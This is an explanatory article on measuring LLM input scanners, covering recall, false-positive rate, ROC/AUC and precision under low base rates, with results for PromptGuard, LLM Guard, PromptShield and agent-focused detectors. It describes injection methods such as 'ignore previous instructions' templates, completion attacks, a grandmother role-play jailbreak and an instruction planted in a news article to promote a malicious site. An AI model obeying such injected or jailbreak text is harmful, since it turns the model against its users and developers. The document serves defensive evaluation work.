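# Benchmarking input scanners for LLM applications: recall, false-positive rate and F-beta

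## What an input scanner does and how its errors are counted

An input scanner is a program that classifies text before it reaches a large language model, usually to block attacks or harmful requests. Researchers often call it a guardrail or a guardrail classifier. An application such as a chatbot or an email assistant sends its model a prompt containing the developer's instructions, the user's message and often outside material, such as a web page or a stored document. The scanner checks some or all of that text first, and the application uses the result to let the prompt through or stop it.

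Developers add this step because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compares the problem with older injection attacks on software, where the standard defence is to keep code and data apart. In a prompt, instructions and data are both ordinary sentences, and the model tends to follow instructions wherever they appear.

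What a scanner looks for varies a good deal:

- Prompt injection is text that tries to make an application's model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attacker may type it directly, or plant it in a page or document that the application will later retrieve.
- A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safety training would have it refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in role play.
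- A plainly harmful request asks for the same material without any trick.
- Personal data and secrets need no attacker at all. A user pastes in a customer's card number or a password, and the scanner's job is to keep it from the model.

Benchmarks mix these categories freely. "Attack" is used below for whatever a given scanner is meant to flag, and every other prompt is benign.

Guardrails can also run while the model is running or afterwards. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that checking the prompt before the model runs avoids generating an answer that nobody should see. But an input scanner can check only the prompt, and some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent.

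In the simplest design, the application discards a flagged prompt and returns a stock refusal. A scanner for personal data can instead redact the sensitive part and pass on the rest. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail framework, can allow a prompt, block it or require a human in the loop, according to Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial*. *Best Practices When Integrating Guardrails*, from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, advises starting with warnings before moving to blocks. The usual metrics record only whether the scanner flagged the prompt, not which of these responses followed.

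### Rules, classifiers and language models as judges

The oldest kind of scanner is a list of patterns, such as banned words or regular expressions that match the shape of a phone number or an access key. These patterns are fast to run and easy to inspect, but they miss anything their author did not anticipate and cannot take context into account. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a test in which a pattern-matching guard mistook a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number for payment card numbers.

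A second approach is to fine-tune a small language model on labelled examples to output a score that is higher for more suspicious inputs. These classifiers need little compute. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* reports average delays for one with 86 million backbone parameters, ranging from about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor to about 213 milliseconds on an ordinary cloud server.

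The third approach is to ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system for AI agents that gives a 30-billion-parameter model the user's query and a description of the agent's purpose, and the model answers "allow" or "block". This takes more computation, and whether it improves detection depends on the test. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences on public datasets and found that small classifiers trained for the study matched or beat much larger models. The paper leaves open whether public data covers real attacks well enough for a small model to suffice or is too limited to show what a large model adds.

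A more recent result favours the large models. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) covers attacks hidden in legal contracts, where prompted language models caught about four times as many of the in-scope attacks as the best dedicated guards, with fewer false alarms. The cheapest good arrangement was a cascade in which Anthropic's small model Haiku screened every contract and a frontier model rechecked only the ones Haiku flagged. The second step added 0.02 cents per document and removed the remaining false alarms on the clean contracts without losing any attacks. Contracts are one narrow kind of text, but they are also the kind where an attack most resembles its surroundings, so I expect the advantage to carry over to other dense documents.

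### LLM Guard

The term "input scanner" comes from the documentation of LLM Guard, an open-source Python library by the security company Protect AI. It divides its checks into input scanners, which run on the prompt, and output scanners, which run on the model's response. The final release has 15 input scanners and 20 output scanners, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. The input scanners include all the simpler techniques: Regex and BanSubstrings match patterns, Secrets finds and redacts keys and passwords, Anonymize swaps names and card numbers for placeholders, and PromptInjection runs a fine-tuned classifier.

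A developer passes a prompt to a scanner, which returns a cleaned version of the text, a true-or-false validity flag and a risk score between 0 and 1. The scanner flags a prompt as invalid if its score is above a threshold, which Protect AI's example sets at 0.5. The library leaves any blocking to the application's code.

In the *Example* from a tutorial by Langfuse, a company that makes monitoring software for language-model applications, a children's story generator uses a scanner set to catch violence. Given the topic "war crimes", the scanner's model returns a violence score of 0.93, and the application asks the user for another topic. The tutorial then tries the PromptInjection scanner, which lets through a prompt asking the model to play a late grandmother who recites a weapon recipe at bedtime, and the model starts to comply.

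Whether that counts as the scanner's mistake is debatable. Protect AI states in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that the underlying classifier does not detect jailbreaks and handles only English. But according to Protect AI's *Changelog*, Laiyer, which created the library and later became part of Protect AI, had removed a separate jailbreak scanner in September 2023, saying it did the same thing as the prompt-injection scanner. A developer could easily have assumed that the prompt-injection scanner covered jailbreaks.

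Langfuse reports another failure, in which a news article contains a planted instruction to advertise a malicious website. The tutorial's code is at fault because it passes only the user's question, about who won a motor race, to LLM Guard, so the classifier never received the article containing the attack. An input scanner checks only the text that a developer sends to it, and a benchmark score will not reveal that an application leaves some text unscanned.

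LLM Guard is no longer maintained. Protect AI published the last release, version 0.3.16, on 19 May 2025. According to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on a competing vendor's blog, the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, after Palo Alto Networks had bought Protect AI. The classifiers behind the scanners are no longer updated either. The package still installs, and researchers still compare other detectors against it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), for example, includes its PromptInjection scanner as an off-the-shelf baseline. For a new application, Cankurt recommends a maintained alternative.

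### The four outcomes

To measure a scanner, a tester needs prompts whose true labels are already known. The test file for OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* is typical: each line holds a piece of text and, for every guardrail under test, a true or false value for whether it ought to fire. The tool runs the guardrails and compares the results with those values. Each prompt then falls into one of four groups:

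- a true positive (TP) is an attack that the scanner flags;
- a false negative (FN) is an attack that it lets through;
- a false positive (FP) is a benign prompt that it flags;
- a true negative (TN) is a benign prompt that it lets through.

Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks. The scanner flags 80 of the attacks and 45 of the benign prompts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
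|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 45 (FP) | 855 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come straight from this table.

**Recall** is the share of attacks that the scanner flags. Other names for it are true-positive rate and detection rate.

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%

**False-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the scanner wrongly flags.

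FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 5%

**Precision** is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks.

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 64%

**Accuracy** is the share of all prompts that the scanner classifies correctly.

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (all prompts) = 935 / 1,000 = 93.5%

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the complement of precision because both count the same 45 prompts. Those prompts are 5% of the benign prompts (the false-positive rate) and 36% of the flagged ones (the complement of precision). The false-positive rate matters to a user with an ordinary question, while an analyst reading through the day's flagged prompts cares about what share of them are benign. Many benchmarks also report an F-beta score, which combines precision and recall.

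Accuracy looks like the natural summary, and for scanners it is close to useless. A "scanner" that never flags anything gets all 900 benign prompts right and scores 90%, only 3.5 points below one that stops four attacks in five. The reason is clear if accuracy is written in terms of the base rate, the share of all prompts that are attacks:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

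With a base rate of 10%, recall supplies a tenth of the result and the handling of benign prompts supplies the rest.

The same thing happens in published results. One of the test sets that Zizzo and colleagues used has 10,327 benign prompts and 376 attacks. They report accuracy, recall and precision for each defence, so readers can work back to approximate counts. The defences include OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, and Granite Guardian, IBM's guardrail model.

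| Defence | Attacks caught (of 376) | False alarms (of 10,327) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 0 | 0 | 96.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 28 | about 15 | 96.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 355 | about 537 | 94.8% |

Measured by accuracy, the model that caught 94% of the attacks is worse than no scanner. One could prefer OpenAI Moderation here if false alarms were very disruptive and attacks nearly harmless, but ranking by accuracy favors it even when nobody has made that judgment. Accuracy can also favor a scanner that flags too much. On Gakh and Bahsi's dataset of 11,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, a program that flagged everything would be 91.7% accurate.

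Even when attacks and benign prompts are about equal in number, accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a scanner makes. Protect AI's model card lists 95.25% accuracy, 91.59% precision and 99.74% recall on 20,000 prompts. It gives no false-positive rate, but one can be calculated from these figures. They imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the classifier made about 950 errors, of which roughly 26 were missed attacks and 924 were false alarms. The false-positive rate was therefore about 9.3%, or one benign prompt in eleven.

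All these counts also depend on what the tester labelled as an attack. Zizzo and colleagues measured the same classifier's recall at 21.7% on another of their test sets, where most of the attacks were jailbreaks and harmful requests.

### Who bears each error

A false negative lets an attack reach the model, which may still refuse it. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes the guardrail and the model then produces harmful content. So they report both the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, which for an input scanner is 1 minus recall, and the share that succeed against the whole system. A successful attack often harms someone other than the sender. An instruction planted in an email can make a user's assistant act against that user, and a prompt that extracts the developer's hidden instructions exposes the application's owner.

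A false positive affects a user who did nothing wrong. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives an example from law, where people have good reason to use alarming words. A user might ask whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article of the criminal code. A model with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions of this type (36%). Users whose questions are wrongly flagged get a refusal, often with no explanation, and GovTech warns that this reduces trust in the whole service.

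Because the two errors affect different people, *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* recommends reporting precision and recall separately instead of combining them into one score. False positives are also more noticeable in use than their rate suggests. At the 5% rate in the invented example, a person who sends 20 ordinary prompts a day will have an average of one blocked daily.

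## The threshold, the ROC curve and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall and false-positive rate describe a scanner at one threshold, the score above which it flags a prompt. Changing the threshold changes the counts of true and false positives and negatives, so the same scanner can have 95% recall in one evaluation and 40% in another without retraining.

### How scores become decisions

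Suppose a tester runs five attacks and five benign prompts through a scanner and sorts them by score. The scores below are invented. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold is just below each score, so that the scanner flags that prompt and every prompt above it.

| Score | True label | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | attack | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | attack | 40% | 0% |
| 0.83 | benign | 40% | 20% |
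| 0.74 | attack | 60% | 20% |
| 0.55 | attack | 80% | 20% |
| 0.40 | benign | 80% | 40% |
| 0.31 | benign | 80% | 60% |
| 0.20 | attack | 100% | 60% |
| 0.12 | benign | 100% | 80% |
| 0.05 | benign | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the scanner flags the top five prompts, four of which are attacks, so its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 20%. A threshold of 0.9 removes the false alarm but halves the recall. A threshold of 0.15 catches every attack but also flags three of the five benign prompts. Each pair of rates is an operating point. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged prompts, so both rates rise or stay the same. To get more recall at the same false-positive rate, a developer needs a scanner that separates attacks from benign prompts better.

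The ROC curve and recall at a fixed false-positive rate depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would change the thresholds but leave the operating points the same. A score of 0.98 therefore does not have to mean a 98% chance of an attack.

Real classifiers often push their scores to the extremes. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, measured PromptGuard, a small classifier that Meta released in 2024, at three thresholds:

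| Threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.8% | 17.0% |
| 0.99988 | 1.0% | 12.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 removes only about two-fifths of the false positives. The rest come from benign prompts that score above 0.999. Reducing the false-positive rate to about 1% requires a threshold with five decimal places, which lowers recall by nearly half.

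### The ROC curve and AUC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the scanner flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one prompt at a time, each attack moves the curve up a step and each benign prompt moves it right a step, until the scanner flags everything and the curve reaches the top right corner. The curve for the ten prompts goes up twice, right once, up twice, right twice, up once and right twice.

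A perfect scanner's curve runs up the left edge and then along the top. A scanner that guesses at random stays close to the diagonal.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen benign prompt, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(attack score > benign score) + ½ × P(attack score = benign score)

The example's five attacks and five benign prompts form 25 pairs. The attacks with scores of 0.98 and 0.91 outscore all five benign prompts, the ones with 0.74 and 0.55 outscore four each, and the one with 0.20 outscores two. The attack has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80.

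The area is the same number because each benign prompt adds a column one-fifth of the chart wide, whose height is the share of attacks that outscore that prompt. From left to right, the heights are 40%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%, which average 80%.

A perfect scanner has an AUC of 1 and a random one about 0.5. AUC is popular because it needs no threshold and, like recall and the false-positive rate, does not depend on the base rate.

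### Why a high AUC can mislead

AUC weights every false-positive rate from 0% to 100% equally, but hardly any application can use most of that range. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

Scanners for AI agents need an even lower false-positive rate, because they may check every email, web page or record that an agent's tools return, and one false alarm can end the task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 agent tasks. Protect AI's second prompt-injection classifier, which LLM Guard's scanner uses, flagged 30.1% of the outputs and at least one output in 69.1% of the tasks. At three or four outputs per task, a 1% false-positive rate would stop roughly 3% of tasks if the errors were independent.

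If an application can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1%, only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC chart matters. That strip can contribute no more than 0.01 to the AUC, so a scanner could catch no attacks at that rate and still have an AUC of 0.99.

Two scanners with similar AUCs can have very different recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for PromptGuard's successor, compares the two versions on a private English benchmark of jailbreaks. AUC rose only from 0.987 in the old version to 0.998 in the new one, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

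*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a milder version of the same thing in detectors that use a language model's internal activations. Two ways of computing the score differed by only 0.007 in average AUC but by 9 points in average recall at a 1% false-positive rate (79.7% against 70.6%). Among models with an AUC above 0.96, recall varied by up to 34 points.

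AUC also doesn't show whether a scanner's default threshold is any good. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 had a higher AUC than PIGuard, another small classifier (0.931 against 0.853), but at its default threshold it caught only 13.6% of the attacks, far fewer than PIGuard. It was better at ranking attacks above benign prompts, but most attacks scored below its threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* therefore treats ranking prompts and deciding which to block as separate tests.

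Recall at a fixed false-positive rate deals with the first problem. The tester picks a tolerable rate, such as 1%, finds the threshold that produces it on the benign prompts, and measures the share of attacks that score above that threshold. With 1,000 benign prompts and no ties, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest benign scores. Because only the benign prompts determine the threshold, recall depends heavily on the few that look most suspicious to the scanner, and the same scanner will have higher recall on a benchmark with easier benign prompts.

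### The PromptShield benchmark

Jacob and colleagues built PromptShield to measure detectors at low false-positive rates, which they thought earlier work had neglected. The benchmark includes conversational prompts, which come straight from a chatbot user, and application-structured prompts, which combine a developer's instruction with a piece of outside data, such as a request for a summary followed by the document.

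The researchers label every conversational prompt in the benchmark benign because users are unlikely to attack themselves and a plain chatbot has no application prompt to subvert. They do not count jailbreaks as attacks. To keep jailbreaks out of the benign data too, they filtered LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with OpenAI's moderation model and dropped anything with a toxicity score above 1%.

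Most of the injections come from four templates, which the researchers applied to benign application prompts:

- a naive attack adds a new instruction to the end of the data;
- an ignore attack first tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions;
- a completion attack first adds a plausible answer to the original task, so that the task looks finished;
- a combined attack uses the fake answer and the request to ignore earlier instructions together.

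The rest come from OpenPromptInjection, a published attack framework, and HackAPrompt, a public hacking competition. To check that the attacks were realistic, the researchers tried 200 injections from the training data on four language models. Between 43% and 59% succeeded, depending on the model.

The training and evaluation data come from different sources:

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
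| Benign | Ultrachat, Alpaca, IFEval | LMSYS, databricks-dolly, natural-instructions, Synthetic Python Problems |
| Injections | Four templates on Alpaca; HackAPrompt | Four templates on databricks-dolly and Synthetic Python Problems; OpenPromptInjection |

Training and evaluation also use different phrases to introduce the injected instruction, with 10 for training and 11 for evaluation. The researchers trained their own detectors on 20,000 prompts and tested all detectors on about 24,000. They chose each threshold on the evaluation data. As far as they could tell, the training data of PromptGuard, InjecGuard and Protect AI's classifiers did not overlap with the evaluation data.

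| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.78% | 12.43% | 9.39% | 1.54% |
| Protect AI v1 | 0.646 | 7.05% | 3.36% | 0%* | 0%* |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.705 | 1.97% | 1.34% | 0.00% | 0%* |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.37% | 16.30% | 6.61% | 4.32% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.00% | 8.39% | 2.10% | 1.48% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa, 184M) | 0.976 | 43.22% | 40.50% | 31.45% | 0%* |
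| PromptShield (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.998 | 94.80% | 87.80% | 65.33% | 47.53% |

Among the five earlier detectors, PromptGuard has the highest AUC by a wide margin. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, it ranks third in recall. It catches about 13% of the attacks, slightly fewer than Fmops, while InjecGuard catches 20%. A buyer who chose by AUC would therefore miss the detector that catches the most attacks at that false-positive rate.

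Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better than PromptGuard at low false-positive rates, but their table only partly supports this. PromptGuard has higher recall at a rate of 0.1%, and InjecGuard leads again at 0.05%. The 0.05% result is also fragile because it depends on very few false alarms. Even if all 24,000 prompts were benign, that rate would allow only 12, and the actual limit is lower because some of the prompts are attacks.

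An asterisk marks entries where no threshold below 1.0 gave the required false-positive rate, so the researchers entered 0% instead of a measurement. The likely cause is tied scores. If a classifier gives its maximum score to 1% of benign prompts, a threshold just below the maximum flags all of them and a threshold at the maximum flags nothing, so no threshold gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The smaller PromptShield model caught 31.45% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so its zero at 0.05% does not mean that its scores are useless.

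PromptShield's own detectors had an advantage, since they trained on the same four attack templates that supply much of the test. I would not expect the 94.8% to carry over to attacks of another kind. The comparison between the different versions of PromptShield is cleaner because they all trained on the same data, and it gives AUC no more support:

| Base model | Parameters | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR |
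|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.998 | 94.80% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751M | 0.985 | 55.60% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | 0.976 | 43.22% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223M | 0.971 | 70.69% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.960 | 67.32% |
| FLAN-T5-small | 61M | 0.942 | 7.56% |

Ranking the six scanners by AUC puts the best and worst in the right places, but the middle four are badly out of order. Of those four, the two with lower AUCs catch more attacks than the two with higher AUCs.

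Another experiment in the paper shows that a threshold produces its intended false-positive rate only on the kind of traffic used to set it. Jacob and colleagues set a threshold that gave the 8-billion-parameter detector a 1% false-positive rate on application prompts. The same threshold gave 1.61% on chatbot prompts, and the figure was 2.15% for a version trained without any chatbot data.

### PromptGuard's 71%, and its successors

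PromptGuard's 12.8% is far below the result published by Meta, its maker. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta paper on security testing, reports that PromptGuard caught 71.4% of indirect injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Meta's original model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, gives an AUC of 0.966 for the same test.

The benign prompts probably explain some of the gap. Meta's benign documents were similar to the attacked ones but had no injection, whereas PromptShield's benign prompts contain many legitimate instructions. The two tests also used different scores. PromptGuard gives one probability for "injection" and another for "jailbreak", and Meta counted an attack as caught under either label. Jacob and colleagues found that the classifier labelled harmless text such as "hello!" as an injection. After contacting the developers, they used only the jailbreak probability.

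The choice of label is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Liu used the sum of both probabilities, as Meta recommends for outside data, and PromptGuard still did poorly on agents' tool outputs.

The five earlier detectors in PromptShield's comparison date from 2023 and 2024. Meta reports 97.5% recall at a 1% false-positive rate for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 88.7% for a smaller one. It attributes these results to a new training objective that penalises overconfidence on benign prompts. Liu found that InjecGuard and its successor, PIGuard, gave identical scores on every input tested.

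Liu's October 2026 comparison includes both of these and several newer models. Two of its test sets use tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate agents at work. The third, BIPIA, has instructions planted in emails, tables and programming answers. All figures are recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
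| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 performs much better than the original for agents but worse on BIPIA. It scores far below 97.5% on all three. PIGuard reaches 95.1% because its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs.

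Horizon-Labs, a 2026 model trained on agent-style text, is the best of the newer detectors on agent data. But on the legal contracts in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, it caught only 31.5% of the attacks in one collection and 38.0% in the other, at the same 1% false-positive rate. Scanners have improved since PromptShield, but a scanner's recall at that rate on one kind of text is still a poor guide to its recall on another.

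### Getting a score from a language model

An ROC curve requires a score for every prompt, but a guard built on a language model may return only a word. For example, Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety model, begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe".

The model does compute a number before it writes that word. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts and turned the probability of its first token, p, into a score:

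- if the model writes "unsafe", the score is p;
- if the model writes "safe", the score is 1 − p.

A prompt that the model classifies as safe with a probability of 0.93 gets a score of 0.07. A threshold of 0.05 would flag it even though the model classified it as safe. Chu and colleagues used these scores to plot precision against recall, and the same scores could also be used to plot an ROC curve.

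Their formula counts all probability not assigned to "safe" as "unsafe". Liu asked two general-purpose models a yes-or-no question about each tool output and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If a model gives 0.60 to the benign answer, 0.30 to the attack answer and 0.10 to other tokens, the first method gives a score of 0.40 and the second gives 0.33. The difference is usually small, but a threshold chosen with one method should not be used with the other.

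A language model can be included in the same comparison as any classifier if its probabilities are available. At a 1% false-positive rate, Liu's Llama 3.1 judge caught 55.3% of the attacks on AgentDojo, 78.3% on τ-bench and 8.3% on BIPIA.

A guard that returns only a verdict, without a score, has a single operating point and therefore no ROC curve. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used Llama Guard 3's plain verdicts on injections from AgentDojo and found 54% recall at a 10% false-positive rate. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate can't be determined from those verdicts, so the fair comparison is with another scanner's recall at 10%.

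Standard software will calculate an AUC from plain verdicts if a tester enters them as zeros and ones. The result is the average of recall and 1 − FPR, which for Llama Guard 3 would be (0.54 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.72. This value describes only one operating point, so it is not comparable with an AUC from real scores.

A developer can move the operating point by rewording the instructions to the model, but only crudely. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried four versions of a judge's prompt on about 10,000 inputs. Recall on indirect injections ranged from 11%, at a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, at 18.9%. The version with 93% recall, which asked the model to act as a security analyst, flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one test set.

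The model can also state its confidence as a number, as in a guardrail described in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*. A language model checks whether an agent's tool calls and the data they return fit the user's request, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer sets the threshold, which is 0.7 in the example configuration.

The documentation is a good example of how to report results. It includes the ROC curve, the AUC and the recall at a 1% false-positive rate for six OpenAI models from 2025. It also describes the test set, which has 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them with a violation. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, has an AUC of 0.993 and a recall of 98.6% at that rate. The smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, has an AUC of 0.943 and a recall of zero.

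The other columns suggest that nano is a working detector despite that zero. At 80% recall, its precision is 98.2%, so it catches 400 of the 500 violations with about seven or eight false alarms among the 500 benign samples, a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5%. Recall therefore jumps from zero at a false-positive rate of 1%, which allows five false alarms, to at least 80% at about 1.5%, probably because nano gives the same top confidence to a large group of samples that includes a few benign ones. Nano would be quite useful in an application that could accept a 1.5% false-positive rate.

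The contract study, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, had the same problem. It reports no recall at a 1% false-positive rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because their stated confidence took too few distinct values to reach that rate. This hardly matters for Opus, which raised no false alarms on the clean contracts. The study also marks several of the small classifiers' results as unstable because so many of their scores tied near 1. Its simplest baseline, a set of five text patterns, either matches or does not, so it also has one operating point and no curve.

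### An error from interpolating between thresholds

Scores with few distinct values can also cause arithmetic mistakes. In a November reanalysis, *SAFE RESEMBLANCE, SILENT PROPAGATION*, Xiao (2026) rechecked the published results of DonkeyRail. This guardrail compares an email agent's reply with the emails the agent retrieved and flags heavy copying, a possible sign that an injected instruction is spreading.

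A tester can find the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 just by counting the benign samples that score 0.5 or more. DonkeyRail's code instead interpolated linearly between the false-positive rates at the nearest ROC curve thresholds above and below 0.5.

The worst result came from a decision tree with a single split, which can give only two scores. Suppose those scores are 0.01 and 0.99. At a threshold of 0.99 the tree flags 1.5% of benign samples, and at 0.01 it flags all of them. Drawing a straight line between these two points gives a false-positive rate of about 51% at a threshold of 0.5. But no sample scores between 0.01 and 0.99, so the true rate at 0.5 is still 1.5%. The published false-positive rate for the real tree was 50.0%. Xiao counted 23 false alarms in 1,500 benign samples, or 1.5%, with 1,491 of the 1,495 positive samples caught.

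All 21 published versions of the classifier had the error. Direct counting changed at least one of the two rates in every version, and the false-positive rate in 19. The error is small for most scanners because they have many more distinct scores than a one-split tree. For DonkeyRail's version with three text-similarity measures, the false-positive rate fell from 2.16% to 1.93%. The AUC didn't change because it depends only on the order of the scores.

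Testers can safely use interpolation to search for a threshold if they then apply the threshold and measure the actual rates. Jacob and colleagues did this for PromptShield. They interpolated to get a first guess, accepted it if the resulting false-positive rate was within 25% of the target, and otherwise kept narrowing the range. A result in their 1% column can therefore come from a false-positive rate between 0.75% and 1.25%, and PromptGuard's was 1.03%.

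## Precision, F1 and F-beta, and how they depend on the share of attacks

Recall counts only attacks and the false-positive rate counts only benign prompts, so neither depends on the share of attacks in the test. Precision does depend on it, so the same scanner at the same threshold can have a precision of 94% on a benchmark and 2% in live traffic, where attacks are rarer. F1 and the other F-beta scores change too, because each is an average of precision and recall.

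### Precision and the base rate

Let p be the base rate and R the recall. Of all the prompts that a scanner reads, a share p × R are attacks that it flags and a share (1 − p) × FPR are benign prompts that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)FPR)

The invented scanner in the first section had 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Its precision was 64% because a tenth of the prompts were attacks. Here is the same scanner on 100,000 prompts at four base rates:

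| Base rate | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94.1% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64.0% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes below a base rate of 10%, because nearly all the prompts are already benign. The number of attacks, however, falls by a factor of ten with each row.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio:

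attacks flagged / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × R / FPR

For this scanner, R / FPR is 16. It flags 16 attacks for every false alarm on a balanced benchmark, and 16 attacks for every 99 false alarms at a base rate of 1%. The same conversion works for a published precision, even if the false-positive rate is unknown. Protect AI reports a precision of 91.59% on a test in which about half the prompts were attacks, which means about 10.9 attacks flagged per false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, dividing by 99 gives 0.11 attacks flagged per false alarm, or a precision of about 10%.

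The conversion corrects for the share of attacks but assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. This is true only if live attacks and benign prompts resemble those in the benchmark.

When attacks are rare, improving recall raises precision only slightly. At a base rate of 1%, raising the example scanner's recall from 80% to 100% would increase its precision from 13.9% to 16.8%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would increase precision to 24.4%. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.8% at a base rate of 1%, and 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%.

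Security researchers knew this problem from intrusion detection, the automated search of computer logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small site that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. With 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, 58% are real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall.

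The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when interpreting a test result. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

He was concerned with the site's single security officer, who has to investigate alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. An analyst who reviews a scanner's flagged prompts would lose trust in the same way. If the scanner blocks prompts automatically without review, low precision is harder to notice, but it still means most of the people whose prompts it blocks did nothing wrong.

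The share of unflagged prompts that are benign is nearly always high. For the example scanner at a base rate of 1%, it is 99.8%, compared with 99% with no scanner.

### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and some benchmarks report the area under it instead of the area under the ROC curve. A lower base rate reduces the area under the precision-recall curve because it reduces precision at every level of recall where the scanner raises any false alarms.

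The ten prompts in the previous section show how much the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the share of attacks. A common way to compute this area is to go down the list of prompts from the highest score and average the precision at each attack. For the five attacks, the precisions are 100%, 100%, 75%, 80% and 62.5%, which average 0.835. If the test contained ten copies of each benign prompt, with the same scores, the average would fall to 0.53, while the area under the ROC curve would still be 0.80. A scanner that guesses at random has an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5 on a balanced benchmark and about 0.01 at a base rate of 1%, so the area means little without the base rate.

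### F1 and F-beta

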